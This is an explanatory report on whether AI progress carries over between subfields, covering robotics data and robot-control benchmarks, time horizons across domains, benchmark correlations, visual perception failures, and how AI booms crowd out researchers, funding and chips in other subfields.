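Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a reason to expect methods to spread from one subfield to others. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a system. This helps at first and is satisfying, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and simpler methods that improve with more compute eventually outperform such systems by a large margin. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning.

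Sutton's examples come from several subfields. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search rather than human strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. If he is right, subfields that look different should end up using the same few methods, and cheaper compute should help them all.

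The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that these systems still relied on human ingenuity. Vision networks worked well, for example, because people had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. A year later the vision transformer learned much of this from data, which supports Sutton, but it needed hundreds of millions of training pictures to do so.

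AlphaFold is also a mixed case. The 2021 version succeeded with a lot of built-in knowledge. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, relied less on comparing related proteins, dropped much of the special geometry and could handle more kinds of molecules. Built-in knowledge may therefore be most useful while a subfield is short of data or compute. Sutton's argument is about the long run, and a general method can take many years to overtake a specialised one in a given subfield.

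### What a general method still needs

A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won, so more chips give it more practice. Few other subfields can turn extra chips into practice this easily.

Language models learned from text already on the internet, but nobody has recorded robot movements on a similar scale, so robotics companies have to create their own data. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from a robotics conference in November 2026, describes a Chinese company called Maniformer that pays people about $12 per usable hour to do housework with hand-held grippers. It has collected more than a million hours since February. At that rate, a million hours would cost about $12 million, far less than a frontier laboratory spends on compute.

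But much of what people submit is unusable, for example because they did the task too quickly. Ordinary video is cheaper still, but it doesn't directly show how a robot should move its joints. The blogger ameliakmichael says companies therefore usually add recordings of people controlling robots by hand.

Some answers are also much easier to check than others. If a program's tests take ten seconds, one machine can check 8,640 attempts a day, and a laboratory can use thousands of machines. A robot that folds a towel in five minutes and works 20 hours a day makes only 240 attempts, and someone has to crumple the towel again after each one. Within AI research, Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect agents to bring larger gains in making finished models run faster, where testing takes few resources, than in designing new kinds of network, where it takes many.

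Contact with physical objects adds further problems. As Rivière and Denain point out, a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Friction is also hard to simulate accurately, so a robot that practised handling objects in simulation may fail with real ones. A humanoid robot must adjust its joints hundreds or thousands of times a second to stay upright. Large language models are much too slow for this, so engineers use a separate controller.

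### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tests whether the rapid growth of time horizons in software is unusual. METR used published scores on existing benchmarks and estimated how long the tasks would take people. For Tesla's driver-assistance software, it used the distance cars travelled before the driver had to take over.

Models had time horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these were doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. Tesla's software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

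A hundredfold increase takes about six and a half doublings. That is a little over two years if each doubling takes four months, and 11 years if each takes 20 months. A subfield that lags 50-fold but doubles every four months is therefore only about two years behind.

The failures in computer use resemble those of robots. In a sample of 550 failures from one benchmark, more than three-quarters involved inaccurate mouse clicks. The models had often planned the right steps but clicked in the wrong place. Mouse control is a narrow problem, and a laboratory can let a model practise it millions of times on virtual machines, so this lag was probably easier to reduce than the lag in robotics.

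METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is unreliable. Many of the task times are estimates, and the Tesla data come from drivers who may use the system only where they expect it to work. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data. The most important problem is that people create benchmarks for tasks that are cheap to run and score, which are also the tasks on which models are likely to improve. The comparison includes nothing like nursing or management. METR now expects time horizons for economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

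### One number that predicts most test scores

If progress carries over widely, a model that is good at mathematics should also be good at other things, and a single number should predict its scores on very different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation in scores on average.

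Different benchmarks also rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different types. Some of this agreement arises simply because the models compared span many years, and almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019.

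Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that whatever improves it improves everything. Or they may have many separate abilities that laboratories improve at the same time because customers want them all. Suppose one company trains its model only on code and the model also gets better at geometry, while another company has separate teams improve code and geometry. The two models' test scores could look identical, although only the first company benefited from transfer.

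Some evidence suggests that AI models have separate abilities. In Epoch AI's analysis, a general factor accounted for about half of the variation in scores. A weaker second factor distinguished models that were good at agent tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on this second factor, and Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. Laboratories also spend heavily on practice material for particular industries, which they would have little reason to do if training in any one area improved performance in all the others.

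To test whether progress carries over between subfields, Epoch AI proposes giving models unusual tasks that they can't have seen in training. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what laboratories train on. The answer matters for forecasts of AI progress because, if abilities are largely separate, laboratories have to pay for every improvement, and broad progress will continue only while funding continues.

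### Where excellent models fail to see

Vision tests show how uneven models still are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four similar questions. In one, a model has to count the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them.

The five best of 18 models gave the right answer 96 to 98% of the time, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and all four versions of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. More time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, so better reasoning did little to correct perceptual errors.

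Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models had failed, so their exam exaggerates how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. It is better evidence of where models are weak. Other tests have found weaknesses in the same area. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found models consistently weak on 2,876 questions that people can answer easily by looking, with tasks ranging from reading text to following moving objects. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks. Errors in perception caused 53% of them and errors in abstract reasoning only 5%. Most of the rest came from failing to infer something the picture didn't show directly.

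When at least five models failed the same task in that study, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. So competing companies' models have the same gaps, perhaps because the companies use similar methods and data.

Poor perception can also make an otherwise safe model act unsafely. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in everyday situations. The models nearly always acted safely when they read a description of the situation, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rates don't apply to normal use, but the difference between text and simulation is large.

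### Mathematics and code compared with robots and cars

Models have made their fastest progress where a computer can check the answer. Kelly and colleagues cite a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. A wrong step in such a proof does little harm, because the checker rejects it and the model can try again.

Until recently, robotics gained little from each new frontier model. In an August 2026 post, ameliakmichael explained that robot companies mostly used small vision-language models to understand commands and identify objects. Those models were already good enough, so a better one hardly improved the robot. ameliakmichael also suggested that future frontier models might be able to control robots themselves.

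That happened within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that it beat existing methods by wide margins on robot tasks. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, Astra isn't designed for the physical world, so robot tasks are the kind of unusual test that Epoch AI wanted. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November, scoring 64.9% on RoboDojo. Outsiders can't rule out that the companies trained these models on robot data, but much of the ability now looks likely to have come from general progress.

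*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) explains why general models could outperform specialised ones at controlling robots. Specialised models learn from the robots and tasks in their training data, and often fail on unfamiliar ones. General models encode much more information about objects and can plan, but until now they were poor at spatial reasoning and couldn't correct movements while making them.

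General models still depend on other software to carry out a robot's movements. Astra did worse when it had to set the angle of each joint than when it chose where the robot's hand should go and let a controller work out how to move it there. In another experiment, Astra planned one to three seconds of movement at a time, and a separate program sent commands to the robot 30 times a second. *VICTR* (2026) concludes from this experiment that Astra plans well but that models built for robots remain better at carrying out movements.

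A November test by the company Artificial Analysis shows the same weakness. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes how nine general models controlled a simulated humanoid. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving any packages. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it had pressed the box between the robot's palms instead of gripping it.

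Still, newer models did much better overall. Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 out of 100, up from 29.1 for Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0, up from 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Better controls help too. In a test with real robot arms by a group called Robocurve, the same Astra model stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts with the original controls and in all ten with improved controls. The typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. Some apparent limits on AI in robotics are therefore due to ordinary engineering that nobody has done yet.

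Doing a task in a test is also much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. Robots already pick items in warehouses with over 99% reliability because companies can arrange the building around them, whereas every home kitchen is different. A roboticist told ChinaTalk in 2025 that developing a general robot brain would be only about 20% of the work needed to make a practical difference.

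Rivière and Denain describe navigation as the most mature area of robotics, with robotaxis already carrying paying passengers in some places. Google started its driverless car project in 2009, but Waymo, which grew out of it, did not open fully driverless rides to the public until 2020, and then only in one part of Arizona. Most of that progress came before large language models were much use, so it owed little to them.

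Self-driving cars also show how slow checking can be when mistakes are rare but serious. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A fleet of 2,500 would need six months, but no company can responsibly put that many on the road without good evidence that they are safe.

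### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could get better at AI research without improving as quickly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability (*C*₁), which helps to improve AI methods, from broad capability (*C*₂), which affects the rest of the economy. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration stays the same, with *C*₁ in place of *C*. For broad capability to accelerate as well, the condition becomes

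ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*₁) × ε(*C*₁, *A*) + *s* > 1

where *s* describes how the benefit of better methods for broad capability changes as methods improve. It is the percentage change in the elasticity ε(*C*₂, *A*) when algorithmic efficiency, *A*, rises by one percent. If better methods help less and less with ordinary work, *s* is negative.

In the earlier example, better agents raised the sum without *s* to 1.06, so AI methods improved at an ever faster rate. Suppose each 1% gain in efficiency reduces its effect on broad capability by 0.1%, so *s* is −0.1. The sum for broad capability is then 0.96, and growth in broad capability slows even while AI research accelerates. This might happen if existing methods were enough to make AI better than people at improving algorithms, but other work required data that nobody had collected.

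Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would plausibly also include much of mathematics and programming, because those tasks are also easy to check, and that it could eventually spread. Epoch AI found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, which is consistent with this view. The robot results of autumn 2026 are evidence against a sharp division, because models built mainly for other work also got better at robot control.

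### Whether lagging subfields lack resources

A subfield can fall behind because companies invest too little in it, perhaps after moving its staff and chips to language models. It can also fall behind because its problems take a long time to solve, no matter how much companies spend. If it lacks only resources, more of them should bring quick gains.

Robotics uses much less compute than frontier AI. According to Epoch AI, the largest models for robot manipulation in mid-2025 typically used about 1% as much training compute as frontier models, even counting the compute used to train the language and vision models inside them. The largest amount used specifically for robot training was about 10^23 operations, roughly one five-thousandth of the total for xAI's Grok 4.

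Many of the best robot models came from companies that also trained much larger models for other purposes. These companies had more chips they could have used on robots but chose not to. Epoch AI concludes that they had no good way to use more compute for robots, probably because they lacked data and suitable hardware.

Training data can make a large difference to how well robots perform. The robot maker Figure reports that its humanoids completed 56% of household trials, such as making a bed or folding towels, in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model that hadn't trained on the company's recordings of human behaviour completed only 9%, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. These are Figure's own results, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. They suggest that robotics is short of useful data, which money can buy, but only as fast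 as people can record it.

Robots are getting cheaper, which should allow more practice. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000), Hindustan Times reports.

Driverless cars are better evidence that money doesn't quickly solve some problems. Companies have spent tens of billions of dollars on them since 2009, yet progress took many years and METR's measure for Tesla was still improving slowly in 2025. The visual failures of frontier models also suggest this, since the models still miss things that people see at once, even though their developers have plenty of chips and pictures. But laboratories may also have worked less on simple visual tasks than on the difficult tests people use to compare models.

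If robotics companies solve their data problem, they could increase training compute a hundredfold with existing chips. Progress that had been slow for years could then speed up suddenly, although the companies would have to take those chips from other uses.

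## How subfields compete for the same people, money and chips

A robotics company that wants a hundred times more training compute has to bid against companies that use the same chips for language models. When supply is temporarily fixed, the buyers who expect the highest return pay more, and everyone else gets less. Economists call this crowding out. It can shrink a subfield even if the subfield's own prospects haven't changed.

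Suppose 100 researchers divide themselves between language models and robotics, and each subfield's work is worth *V* × √*n*, where *n* is its number of researchers and *V* reflects how valuable investors expect the subfield to be. Employers bid until one more researcher is worth the same in both, which happens when

*n*(language) / *n*(robotics) = (*V*(language) / *V*(robotics))²

If language models and robotics have the same expected value, each subfield gets 50 people. If the expected value of language models doubles, they get 80 people and robotics gets 20. Robotics loses 60% of its researchers, and pay rises by 58% in both subfields.

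For robotics to have 50 people again, the pool would have to grow to 250, which takes about three and a half years at 30% growth a year. But if the expected value of language models doubles again by then, the pool would have to reach 850. Other subfields therefore recover only if the supply of people grows faster than the leading subfield's appeal.

### What researchers work on

The worry that AI research is narrowing is older than ChatGPT. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, picked out the AI papers among 1.84 million scientific preprints and used an algorithm to sort their vocabulary into several hundred topics. They then measured diversity in three ways. The first was how evenly papers were spread over the topics, and the second was how different the topics were from one another, whatever their size. The third combined the two by adding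 up

*p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ × *d*ᵢⱼ

for every pair of topics, where *p* is a topic's share of papers and *d* is the distance between the two topics. Two unrelated topics (*d* = 1) score 0.25 if each has half the papers, but only 0.09 if one has 90%.

The first and third measures rose strongly after 2012, when deep learning took off, and stagnated from 2017. The second levelled off earlier. So by 2020, AI research had stopped getting more diverse, but there was only weak evidence that it had narrowed.

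Klinger and colleagues also found that research involving companies was less diverse than other research on all three measures. Companies concentrated on language, vision, advertising and the hardware for deep learning, while academics did more work on health, law and ethics. Large technology companies recruit heavily from leading universities, so this hiring probably changes what the field studies as well as where people work. But research from MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon was also among the least diverse, although those estimates are very uncertain.

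Later studies show more concentration. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the terminology of pairs of papers from each year between 2015 and 2025. Computer science papers became steadily more alike, while papers in mathematics and physics did not. The trend began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. This is compatible with the earlier result from Klinger and colleagues, who looked only within AI. If researchers in other parts of computer science take up deep learning, the whole discipline becomes more uniform even if AI does not. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also found that language models were changing research priorities across 77 computer science conferences.

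A subfield's share of papers can fall without its number of papers falling. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts papers at five leading AI conferences, which lets us compare the two.

| Papers at five conferences | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "language model" in their keywords | Under 340 | 3,720 | Over 10-fold |
| All others | About 8,400 | About 16,100 | 1.9-fold |
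| Total | 8,733 | 19,800 | 2.3-fold |

The rest of AI research nearly doubled while its share fell from 96% to 81%. The clearest losses were in the topics closest to language models. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, the number of papers on machine translation peaked in 2019, and the numbers for grammar correction and for working out what a pronoun refers to have levelled off or fallen. Some of this is relabelling, since a paper that uses a language model to translate may now count under language models. The study also tracks topics rather than people, so it can't show how many translation specialists changed subject.

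Universities may add to the concentration through hiring. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* warns that departments could recruit mainly in areas with outside funding. In fiscal year 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American computing research, made about 20% fewer new grants, though its budget was steady. In the latest year of a survey of American computing departments, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending in the bottom quarter barely grew. These figures show money concentrating in fewer places, but not which topics lost funding.

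### Chips inside Meta and in universities

Meta has to divide its chips between recommender systems and frontier models. The recommender systems serve its main business by choosing the posts and advertisements that users see, while Meta Superintelligence Labs builds the frontier models. Outside estimates cited by Epoch AI put the split at roughly half and half in mid-2025. Later that year Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", so frontier models probably get a larger share now. Nobody outside the company knows the split for 2026.

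Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory had the equivalent of about 996,000 H100s in December 2025 (range 606,000 to 1.64 million). Meta owned about 2.3 million in total, but these figures give only a rough idea of the laboratory's share, because some of Meta's chips were not yet running and it had also begun to rent from other companies.

Even a large shift might not have left the recommender systems with fewer chips. If the frontier share of Meta's chips rose from 50% to 70%, the recommender systems would lose chips only if Meta's total grew by less than two-thirds. The world's stock of AI compute has been growing faster than that, so Meta could plausibly have given more chips to both. The recommender systems also benefit from frontier research, since they now use large transformers too.

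Universities can't bid at this level. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions and found that a typical academic can use about four GPUs. Respondents could usually keep the chips for days at a time, but several complained of long waits. One professor's college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four graphics cards. The figure is approximate because the survey recruited through social media and word of mouth, but *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes similar conditions, with a typical campus sharing a few hundred data-centre GPUs among all its researchers.

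A few GPUs are enough for some important work, since about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed little compute to develop. But academics can't check whether their methods still help in a model thousands of times larger.

The evidence that more compute leads to better academic research is mixed. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found no consistent link between a group's number of GPUs and its number of papers. Total computing speed was a better predictor, especially for companies. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) studied papers from leading language-processing conferences and reached the conclusion in its title. Comparisons like these can't easily separate the effect of compute from the effects of a rich laboratory's other advantages, such as better-known staff.

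Governments can give academics chips without making them bid. An American pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. Anthropic spent about as much on compute every eight hours that summer, though the award is only part of what the resource will cost.

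### How investors divide their money

Investors strongly favoured general AI models and the infrastructure behind them in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI companies at $344.7 billion, more than twice the 2024 total.

| Focus of the company | Investment in 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion | 42% |
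| Data management and processing | $31.6 billion | 9% |
| Medicine and healthcare | $11.8 billion | 3% |
| Autonomous vehicles | $7.9 billion | 2% |
| Robotics | $7.8 billion | 2% |

The table has no separate row for language models. They are counted under generative AI, which also includes image and video generators and received $170.9 billion, or half the total. Venture Capital Journal's *Funding for AI dominated in VC in 2025* uses a narrower count of AI investment and reports that 40% went to companies building large general models. The robotics figure depends even more on definitions. PitchBook counted $5.8 billion for robotics start-ups in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

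Start-up funding became more concentrated in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic took 43% of the $510 billion that start-ups of all kinds raised in the first half, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But the other start-ups still raised $293 billion in those six months, two-thirds of the total for all start-ups in 2025, so investors were bringing in new money as well as moving it between companies.

AI's share of venture capital rose from about 27% in late 2022 to 77% in the first half of 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Spadek o jedną trzecią rok do roku*. But start-ups outside AI probably didn't receive less in total. Figures in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) imply that they raised about $203 billion in the first nine months of 2026, somewhat more than a year earlier.

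The number of deals fell by 18% overall and by 21% within AI. Crowding out among start-ups therefore shows up mainly as fewer companies getting funded. National Law Review's *Q3 2026* reports that about a third of all venture capital in the third quarter went to 27 companies.

### The hardware lottery

Ideas also compete for chips, which suit some ideas better than others. Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

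Suppose method A needs 100 units of arithmetic and runs at 50% of a chip's peak speed, while method B needs 50 units but runs at 5%. A finishes in 200 units of time and B in 1,000. Researchers with a fixed amount of chip time will choose A, although B needs half as much arithmetic.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s researchers had most of the methods they needed for it, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the calculations. Most of the field worked instead on systems of logical rules, which suited the popular programming languages of the time. Neural networks became popular only after researchers started using graphics chips made for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

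Today's AI chips are even more specialised. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for the calculations in standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of writing it one token at a time. Hooker acknowledges that this kind of evidence is limited because nobody knows how a losing idea would have done on hardware designed for it.

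According to Hooker, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and is worth making only if people will use it for more than three years. That cost is now small for a frontier laboratory, but the chip's designer would also need a manufacturer with spare capacity, which is hard to find during a shortage.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available, which also helps create a market for the chips. AI agents could make this easier. They can already write very fast low-level code for existing chips, so an unusual method may no longer need a large team of engineers to run well.

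### When a boom helps other subfields

A boom can also increase the total supply of people, money and chips. High pay attracts students, sales of one product pay for factories that can supply others, and experienced researchers leave to start companies. Whether this growth outweighs the competition depends on how quickly each resource can move between subfields and how quickly its total supply can grow.

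| Input | Time to move between subfields | Time to add more |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Days to months | Months |
| Chips | Hours within a company, longer under rental contracts | About half a year for an order, three to five years for a new factory at full output |
| Researchers | Months | Months for people who retrain, four to eight years for a doctorate |

Crowding out should therefore be brief for money, last several years for chips, and last longest for specialists. The conference papers fit this pattern. Khanbayov and Kurban found that major topics typically surge within one to three years, which is less time than a doctorate takes, so most people who wrote the first wave of papers on large language models must already have been researchers or students when the wave began.

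Training people in advance would help, but it is hard to know which topics to train them in. Khanbayov and Kurban tested an early-warning rule that flags new topics growing quickly at several conferences. The rule did twice as well as picking topics at random, but only 19 of the 71 topics it flagged in 2022 had at least tripled by 2025.

Investment in AI can spread quickly to other subfields, such as robotics. Chinese companies developing AI-powered robots raised $13.8 billion in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026). Yicai attributes the increase to breakthroughs in language models, government support and hopes of stock market listings. In the United States, Physical Intelligence, whose founders include developers of RT-2, raised $600 million in November 2025. But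 researchers who leave a lab don't always move to a different subfield. Former OpenAI researchers raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, which also builds general models.

Chips have been slower to spread. The world's stock is growing quickly, but universities and small companies paid more to rent the same machine as prices rose during 2026. They may have to wait for the factories due to open in 2027 and 2028, and even then frontier laboratories could buy most of the new output.

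The loss of specialists could outlast the boom. If a university's only expert in a subfield leaves for a language-model company, nobody there trains the next students in it. CSET warned in the early 2020s that concentrating compute in a few rich research centres could shrink the supply of talent, and recommended helping researchers with small and moderate budgets keep contributing.
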